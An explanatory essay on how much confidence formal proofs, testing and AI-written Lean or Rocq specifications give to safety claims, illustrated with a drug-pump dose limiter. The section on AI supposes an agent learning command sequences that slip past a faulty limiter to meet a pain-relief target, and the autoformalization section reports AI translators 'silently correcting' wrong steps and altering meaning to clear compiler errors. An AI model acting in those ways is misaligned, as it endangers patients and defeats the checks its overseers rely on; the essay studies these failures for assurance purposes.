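In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two rules for general use, because the rules give very low results for large arguments and don't account for why an argument has several claims. They now choose a formula according to how the claims relate to each other. For example, they take a weighted average if each claim covers a separate share of the possible problems. In one of their examples, three claims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 give an overall confidence of anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the formula. An average would be wrong for the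 pump, because a working limiter gives no protection against a command that bypasses it. All five premises have to hold, so the product of conditional estimates remains appropriate.

In defending the use of numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby cite two historical cases. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low, while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that numbers can clarify a decision or suppress judgment, depending on how people use them. In 2024 they wrote that the absolute values "carry little significance" and that the calculation was meant to compare arguments, or parts of one argument.

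The pump's engineers could use it that way when deciding between proving A and doing a better search for hazards. If the search would raise E from 0.90 to 0.95, the proof would add more to the product only if confidence in A starts below about 0.95. The hazard search should therefore come first whether confidence in A is 0.98 or 0.99.

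## What is gained when proof and testing support the same claim?

The top claim follows only if all five of the pump's claims are true, so each one adds doubt. Two separate lines of support for one claim, which engineers call legs, can reduce doubt because one may be sound where the other fails. Claim A, that the limiter never passes a dose above the programmed limit, could have a proof as one leg and tests as the other. A 1997 British defence standard suggested this combination for safety-critical software.

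*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) calculates the confidence gained by combining testing with proof. The testing argument assumes that the tests represent real use, and the proof argument assumes that the specification captures what the engineers need. Suppose each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case the argument that relies on it gives no support. The tests are only a sample, so they leave a further 10% doubt even if their assumption is true. The tests alone then give 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.19 × 0.10, or 1.9%, so together they give 98.1% confidence. But if the assumptions are always false together, adding the tests to the proof leaves confidence at 90%.

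Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely. Engineers who discover that their tests did not reflect real use have reason to wonder what else they misunderstood, including the specification. For example, the nurse's limit on the pump applies to any 60-minute period. If the engineers read "hour" as a clock hour, a limiter set to 10 mg would allow 10 mg at 9:55 and another 10 mg at 10:05. If the formal statement and the tests both count by the clock, the proof succeeds and every test passes despite this error.

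### A model of two legs with shared assumptions

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies this problem with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each depends on the others. The claim is that a safety system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when it has to act. The proof leg depends on the specification, and the testing leg depends on the oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether an output was correct. The model pessimistically assumes that every program passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

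Littlewood and Wright calculated how much doubt remains after the best possible results, which are a successful verification and 4,602 tests without a failure. In an example they call reasonably plausible, the doubt is 0.12 with either the proof or the tests alone, and 0.045 with both.

This example is more favourable than it looks because a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle less likely, whereas Littlewood and Wright expect the opposite in practice. The specification has a 0.35 chance of being wrong and the oracle a 0.50 chance, so the chance that both are wrong would be 0.175 if the two flaws were independent. In the example it is only 0.10. The top row of the table shows their published result, and the other rows apply their formula to the same numbers but change how the flaws are related.

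| Relation between the flaws | Chance that both are wrong | Doubt with proof alone | Doubt with tests alone | Doubt with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide less often than by chance | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| They are independent | 0.175 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| A wrong specification always comes with a wrong oracle | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.116 |

In the bottom row, more than 4,000 clean tests reduce the doubt left by the proof only from 0.120 to 0.116.

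A second leg can even lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 10,006 clean tests raise confidence in the claim from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful verification by itself raises it to 96.6%. The two together give only 96.7%. Adding the proof to the tests has therefore made the doubt almost ninety times larger. The numbers in the example show how this happens:

1. At the start, the expert is almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the program is free of faults. Most probably it has faults that cause a failure very rarely, which is good enough for the claim.
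2. The tests find no failures. This rules out most programs that fail often, so confidence in the claim becomes very high.
3. The verification succeeds. Verification against a right specification would almost always have exposed a faulty program, so either the program has no faults or the specification is wrong. The expert thought a faultless program very unlikely, so the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.04% to 3.7%.
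4. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle. The expert therefore has to discount the tests as well, and confidence in the claim falls.

In their explanation, Littlewood and Wright emphasise that a long run of clean tests also gives reason to doubt the oracle, and through it the specification. But this effect raises the probability of a wrong specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, so the successful verification accounts for nearly all of the change. Similarly, if everyone expects the pump limiter's code to contain bugs and the proof succeeds at the first attempt, it is sensible for a reviewer to check whether the formal statement is too weak.

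Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs in this example, such as near certainty about the specification, and they take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. They searched for the reverse case, in which clean tests lower confidence after a successful verification, and found none. They proved that it cannot occur in their model when the claim is that the system never fails. A system that never fails passes every test, so clean tests can only rule out systems that do fail. Claim A is of this kind, so by this reasoning the engineers should test the limiter even after proving it correct.

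### The probability of perfection

If its assumptions hold, a proof shows that software never fails in the way the proof covers, rather than that it fails at some low rate, such as once in a billion hours. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, therefore proposed that assessors estimate a probability of perfection, the probability that a component has no design fault that would ever make it fail in use. Littlewood observed that people may find a claim of perfection easier to believe than a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Simplicity and proof can support a claim of perfection, but assessors who accept that a component has faults would need an impracticable amount of testing to show that those faults almost never cause failures.

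Software with a valid proof can still be imperfect if its requirements are wrong. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) suggests that after careful checking, an assessor could put the probability of imperfection at about 10⁻⁴. Rushby would attribute most of this to mistakes or gaps in the formalization, and only about 10⁻⁵ to errors in the theorem prover. These figures come from personal experience, and nobody had yet assessed such probabilities for real systems.

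Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the idea to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software at all. The requirement is that no catastrophic failure should occur in the entire life of an aircraft type. Let *p* be the probability that the software is free of faults, and *f* the probability that it fails on a given flight if it is faulty. Then

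P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If *p* is 0.99, the chance of no failure is at least 99% for any number of flights. By contrast, software known to fail once in 10 million flights would almost certainly fail within 100 million. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by 2014.

Regulators also want some protection in case the software is faulty, and this has to come from experience. Flight tests might provide only 1,000 flights, far too few to predict a whole lifetime. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. They offer this as a hypothesis about what certification achieves, and propose asking certifiers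 whether they find it plausible and what values of *p* they would give.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Some safety systems have two channels, either of which can make the system safe. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, either a computerised system with about 100,000 lines of code or a much simpler hard-wired system can shut down the reactor. The safety case needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, which is the product of the 10⁻³ claimed for the computerised system and the 10⁻⁴ claimed for the hard-wired one.

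Multiplying two channels' failure rates is wrong because some demands are harder than others. Suppose each channel fails only on the hardest 1% of demands, and on one in ten of those, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently on those hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all demands, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying their overall rates gives. The Sizewell argument was that the 10⁻⁴ failure rate given for the simple system was cautious enough to make up for any dependence. Littlewood objected that nobody knew how much dependence there was.

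Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple channel is imperfect instead of its failure rate. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

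P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The two sides would be equal if an imperfect B failed every time A did, which is very pessimistic. The right-hand side equals P(A fails | B is imperfect) × p_B. B's imperfection is a permanent property of its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore just p_A, and

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

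If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of demands. We can multiply these numbers even if some demands are harder than others, because whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand.

The derivation treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these may depend on each other. Littlewood and Rushby point out that an assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust B less. They allow for this by adding a probability *C* that something common to both channels is wrong, in which case they assume the system always fails. With C = 10⁻⁵, the bound in the example becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵.

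*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) derives bounds that hold however the beliefs depend on each other. It also relaxes perfection to "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability so small that the system would probably never fail in its lifetime. In one example, an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻². In the worst case, both 5% doubts are right together and the system then always fails, so the expected failure probability could be as high as 0.05. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is below 10⁻³ and p_B is below 0.1, the bound falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. These two certainties lower the bound almost ten-thousandfold, so reviewers should ask what supports them.

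### What carries over to AI

Nobody can credibly claim that a large trained model is perfect, so in an AI system the probability of perfection applies to small conventional parts such as the limiter. The two-channel bound fits the pump fairly well if channel A is the agent and channel B is the limiter. Suppose the agent requests too much of the drug in 1 of every 1,000 commands, and the limiter has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The bound is then 10⁻⁵ per command, or an average of at most ten excessive doses per million commands. But this average combines a 99% chance that the limiter never lets an excessive dose through with a 1% chance that it lets through as many as 1,000.

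The derivation assumes that a fault in the backup does not make the main system fail more often. This is true of the reactor but less safe to assume for an AI agent. An agent might discover that certain sequences of commands get past a faulty limiter, and use them more often if larger doses help it meet a target such as pain relief. It would then request excessive doses more often when the limiter is imperfect, and p_A × p_B would be too low. Tests of the agent with a working limiter would not reveal this.

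A misunderstood requirement can weaken both legs of claim A. If one language model writes the formal statement and the tests from the same sentence, it may read "hour" as a clock hour in both. Rushby recommended generating tests automatically from the formal specification. These tests can show that the program departs from the specification on real hardware, but not that the specification counts hours by the clock. To catch that error, the hospital needs an oracle from someone who has not seen the specification, such as a pharmacist who checks the delivery logs for any 60 minutes with too much drug. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the remaining doubt is 0.116 if flaws in the specification and the oracle always occur together, and 0.069 if they are independent.

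## Does the formal statement say what the words say?

A proof checker misses the clock-hour error because it never compares the formal statement with the sentence people repeat, such as "the limiter never passes a dose above the limit". A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as that sentence. Whether a statement is faithful has become a more pressing question with autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language by an AI system, because often no person has read the result.

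### Errors that a proof attempt exposes, and errors that it hides

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for people who meet such claims in the news, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A first attempt to state it in Lean might be:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

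In words, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is fairly harmless, because no proof of the statement would pass the checker, and anyone who tried to write one would soon notice that zero is a counterexample.

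An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave an autoformalizer called Kimina the step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The step is wrong, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ, or 45. Kimina's translation was equivalent to:

`theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51`

This can be proved because Kimina had declared *x* a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 (3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9). Any conclusion follows from assumptions that cannot all be true, so the proof is valid but establishes nothing useful. Such a proof is called vacuous. When the step contained the correct number, 45, Kimina declared *x* a real number, as it should have.

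The limiter's proof could fail in the same way. Suppose the formal version records every amount in whole milligrams and assumes that the pump's smallest dose is more than 0 mg but less than 1 mg. No whole number fits, so the assumptions contradict each other, and a prover could establish h + p ≤ L for any program, including one that passes every command unchanged.

A statement can be trivial even when its assumptions are possible. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, has a maximum. The first is correct. The second omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes it false. The third changes "some point has a value at least as high as every point" to "for every point, some point has a value at least as high". This is true of any function, because the two points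 can be the same. Lean accepts all three statements. An attempt to prove the second would fail, but a proof of the third would look like a proof of the intended theorem.

*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter article from March 2026, describes the same fault in software. An AI-written model of a security tool defined an import as allowed if the policy permits unsigned data or the data is signed. It then included a check that signed data may be imported, which is true by definition. The equivalent for the pump would be to define a safe dose as any dose the limiter passes, then prove that the limiter passes only safe doses. The article reports this problem in almost every AI-written specification its author saw, but warns that the observation might soon be out of date.

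### How often AI translations are unfaithful

Cornish and colleagues measured how often autoformalizers hide a mistake. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, and used a language model to introduce a small error into each. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a wrong step was provable, the system had "silently corrected" it.

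All four systems trained specially for the task did this at high rates, and those best at translating correct steps were also the most likely to correct wrong ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a likely side effect of training systems to produce correct Lean proofs. Their test can detect only some unfaithful translations. For example, a system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

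Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, checked whether translations into Lean kept the original meaning. They gave 227 statements from university textbooks to an agent based on GPT-5.2. Of its translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed. Two language models acting as judges accepted 131 as faithful, or 57.7% of all 227 statements and 66% of those that compiled. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, quote an earlier version of the study, in which 89.5% compiled and 60.5% were judged faithful.

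Human reviewers then examined the 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. They confirmed 54 as real errors, so at least 27% of the compiling translations were wrong. Much of the problem came from letting the agent see the compiler's error messages, because an agent that keeps revising until the errors stop sometimes changes the meaning to get rid of them. Without any tools, the model produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. Accepted translations also rose from 45 to 127, so the messages helped overall.

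Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt per statement and no tools, and about 95% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of them. A closer review by two newer models classified only 4 of the 54 as translation errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the two translating models may have seen these public textbooks in training. Still, the results suggest that the best current models rarely misstate ordinary textbook mathematics.

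A hospital's safety requirement may be harder to translate than a textbook theorem. Feng, Mao and colleagues point out in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) that even mathematical statements take their meaning partly from surrounding material and unstated conventions. Lean's library has carefully checked definitions of continuity and compactness, but it has no such definition of "the limit" on a particular hospital's pumps.

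A faithful statement can also be the wrong one to cite. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had claimed only that the code went with the paper. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture itself.

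### Specifications of software

A specification can be too weak to rule out bad programs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an AI-written specification for a program that swaps capital and small letters. For a small letter, the specification requires only that the result be a capital letter, so a program that turned every small letter into Q would meet this requirement. The verification tool reported no errors because the real program also satisfies the specification.

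*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write specifications for programming problems in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers are not both even, so it accepts 3 and 6. Other specifications left out conditions that the problem guarantees about its inputs, or rejected correct answers. Tolmach and Klaus report that language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

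An AI system can also copy a program's bug into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studies specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. In two groups of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 specifications that repeated the program's mistake and 25 that were merely too weak. An AI system that reads the pump's code before writing the specification could copy the clock-hour error into it.

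Verification often checks a model of the program instead of the program itself, and this model can also be wrong. *SysMoBench* (2025) asks AI systems to read the code of real systems and model it in TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to check systems that run many processes at once. According to Tolmach and Klaus, leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the code. For Etcd, a system that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines, Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the paper on Raft, the algorithm Etcd uses. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. A TLA+ model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes in a set, although the real code overwrites them.

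Even subtraction could make the pump's code behave differently from the model. Suppose the limiter computes L − s, a nurse lowers the limit from 10 mg to 5 mg, and the patient has already received 8 mg. With natural numbers in Lean, 5 − 8 is 0, so the modelled limiter correctly passes nothing. In the programming language C, with 32-bit numbers that cannot be negative, 5 − 8 wraps around to 4,294,967,293. The limiter passes the smaller of that number and the requested dose, so the real pump would deliver the requested dose in full. A proof that the modelled limiter stops at the limit would be valid but would not apply to this code.

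### Does a checked theorem support the written proof?

In 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up". As Scientific American explains, this means that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They object that people may also take the code as a check of the written proof, which differs from the Lean proof.

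They first show how this can happen with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factoring is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem was true, but the user's argument for it was wrong. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, a system given a faulty written proof can pass only by finding a different one.

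In OpenAI's written proof, one lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also has a different estimate involving the fluid's pressure, which it proves by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

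Whether the difference matters depends on what readers want from a formalization. DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that a formal derivation corresponds to a written proof only if it represents the theorem adequately and tracks the proof's steps. OpenAI's main possible reply is that the theorem's truth depends only on the first condition. This seems right for a safety argument that cites only the theorem, because any valid proof is enough if the formal statement about the limiter is faithful.

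Engineers sometimes rely on other claims in the written proof besides the theorem, however. Suppose the written proof for the limiter includes a lemma that patients stay within the limit even if the sensor reads up to 1 mg low, but the Lean proof assumes an exact sensor. Lean would then confirm the main theorem but not the lemma. If the hospital relied on the lemma to buy a cheaper sensor, that decision would have no machine-checked support.

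Bastounis and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, about a hypothetical textbook that uses "the least number *n*" for which some equation has no solution, without showing that such an *n* exists. If none exists, the passage has no faithful translation. An AI system could still produce a version that compiles, because Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in every such case whether *n* exists, even given a solution to the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but it doesn't prevent a person or an AI system from correctly translating one sentence about a pump.

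Their practical evidence is more relevant to the pump. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but a Lean user who read them reported that none was accurate. The project did check for faithfulness, but mainly by using other AI systems.

### Ways to check the match

Vacuous proofs are the easiest of these faults to detect. Engineers can look for one set of values that satisfies all the assumptions. For the limiter, they could take a limit of 10 mg, with 4 mg delivered and a sensor reading of 4 mg. In the faulty version, they would find no value for the smallest dose. Finding one set of values shows only that the assumptions can all be true together, and the assumptions could still exclude most real patients. Engineers can also change the conclusion to one that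 should be false, for example by replacing "at most *L*" with "at most half of *L*", and run the prover again. If it still finds a proof, something is wrong with the assumptions or definitions.

A second check is to prove consequences that ought to follow from the formal statement. For example, two doses of 10 mg given ten minutes apart should always violate a limit of 10 mg. If the formal version counts by clock hours, the proof will fail and alert the engineers to the misunderstanding. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used a similar method on 110 small programs. Ordinary test cases exposed some wrong specifications in programs that had passed verification. Four specifications had faults in unusual cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four once the researchers added tests that were expected to fail.

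Two people can also write the formal statement separately and check whether a proof of one version yields a proof of the other. *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented an AI-written Lean proof of a conjecture from alignment theory. A commenter had already formalized the same conjecture independently and without AI. With a little connecting code, the AI's proof also proved the commenter's version. This is good evidence against a slip by either author, though not against a shared misunderstanding.

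Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential testing, which means turning the model into a runnable program, giving it and the original program the same generated inputs, and comparing the outputs. This could catch the limiter's subtraction error as soon as an input had the sensor reading above the limit. It does not prove that the model and the original program are equivalent.

Someone has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents three small Lean files that pass every automated check but are misleading. One proves 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system with only one element. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a theorem in quantum computing. The team and an author of the original paper then read the main theorem and every definition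 it depends on, down to Lean's basic concepts, but did not need to read the proofs.

Even the definitions can be too long to read easily. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The Xena post estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the statement, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof exists. If a definition had left out a real group, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that lets in too much would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof's existence is no evidence against that kind of error.

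Readers can also disagree about a formal statement. Zhang and colleagues asked three reviewers to grade a Lean statement about sets of matrices, and the reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The statement was false, because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The limiter's statement is only a few lines long, but a pharmacist may not know such conventions, and an engineer who does may not know what the nurse means by an hour, so they would need to read it together.

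## Where have systems with proofs still failed?

Even if the pharmacist and the engineer agree on the limiter's formal statement and a checker accepts the proof, the pump could still fail, and the history of verified software suggests where. Researchers have looked for bugs in programs with machine-checked proofs, and in 2026 AI systems began to write such proofs for widely used software.

### Bugs around the verified code

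*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They are distributed systems, which run on several machines and have to keep their data consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, some gave clients wrong results, and some undermined the verification itself.

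Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients. The other five were in the specifications and the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols, although protocol errors are common even in mature systems without proofs.

In Chapar, for example, a network that delivered the same message twice could make the data inconsistent, because the verified part assumed that this never happens. A crash while Verdi was saving a copy of its state could destroy data. IronFleet's specification did not require each client request to take effect exactly once, so the proof would still have succeeded if someone had removed the code that ensures this. IronFleet's build tool also had a fault that could make it report a successful verification when the prover had crashed.

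A system with a valid proof can fail only through a false assumption, a poor specification or a faulty tool, so it was expected that the bugs would be outside the proofs. The more useful finding is that the false assumptions concerned only a small part of the trusted base, mostly the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for that boundary that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. However, their method would probably have missed most bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so the study can't show that such bugs are rare.

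The pump's limiter could have a bug like Verdi's. The limiter needs a record of how much drug the patient received in the past hour. If the pump loses this record when a nurse changes the battery, *s* returns to zero and the limiter allows another 10 mg, even if the patient has already received 10 mg. The proof assumes that *s* always equals *h*, so it does not cover a restart that erases the record.

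### Testing a verified compiler

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran the same tests on verified and unverified systems, a comparison that Fonseca and colleagues did not make. The systems were compilers, which translate source code into machine code. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generates random valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

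Researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested, even CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert came with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires, but the proof did not cover the whole compiler, so the researchers could compare its verified and unverified parts.

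A compiler's middle end rewrites the program to make it faster. Csmith found bugs in the middle end of every other compiler it tested but none in CompCert's, which was verified. CompCert's wrong code came from its front end, which reads the source program and was partly unverified. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith had found no wrong code from the development version in about six years of processor time.

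Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's model of the hardware. For some programs, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The model left out this limit because its developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject numbers that didn't fit. It did, so the error was harmless. If the assembler had instead cut the number to 16 bits, the compiled program would have been wrong despite the proof.

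This comparison is the best evidence that proved code fails less often, because the same tool tested every compiler. But CompCert performs fewer optimizations than compilers such as GCC, so it has fewer places for bugs, and people who write proofs may also write more careful code. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole result, since bugs did appear in CompCert's unverified parts.

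### Proofs written by AI

CompCert took specialists years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from tests people had already written for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library.

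According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned these tests into formal statements that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel, the small core of the checker, confirmed them. The work took a few weeks. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

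Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory reserved for them, an error attackers can often exploit. Before the project, a reviewer might reasonably have been highly confident in a library that had survived years of fuzzing. These bugs suggest that such confidence was often too high. If so, a proof adds more than it would to a claim that is already nearly certain.

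The proofs took up about 180 million lines, or around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody could read them all, and with a sound checker nobody needs to. The limits of the formal statements matter more:

- The proofs are about a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one task at a time.
- They cover only the chosen entry points, and a library can have other functions that these never call.
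- A library that returned a wrong answer without crashing would usually satisfy the statement.
- Some libraries needed repairs, and for these the proof applies to the repaired code, not to copies already in use.

Anthropic also published specifications for entry points where Claude could not find a proof, so the 239 successes do not show how often the method works.

If a proof covers machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, makes this point about a similar project for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. The advantage applies only to the exact program in the proof. If a hospital recompiles one of the 123 libraries for an x86 computer, it has to trust the new compiler, and Yang and colleagues found that every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code.

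### The Signal proofs and who approves the specification

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a project that went beyond proving the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the core library of the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes private again some time after a break-in. The proofs apply to machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones.

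The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, though *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a figure of over three million. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the formal description of the processor.

In this project, one agent writes the specification under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. A proving agent therefore cannot succeed by replacing a hard statement with an easier one. But the people who guided and approved the specification are still responsible for whether it is the right one. Reading its 26,000 lines is possible but laborious. It is nearly five times as long as the definitions behind Axiom's classification of finite simple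 groups, which are already hard for anyone to check.

The proofs also don't cover the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the verified program is a small one the team built around libsignal for two-person conversations. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the proofs leave out, including group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker might guess them and read the messages even though all the theorems still held.

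The work found no new flaws in the parts of Signal's code it covered, in contrast to the hundreds of bugs in the Anthropic project, possibly because Signal's code had already received unusually close attention. The main benefit of a proof for code like this is that it rules out flaws that people may have missed.

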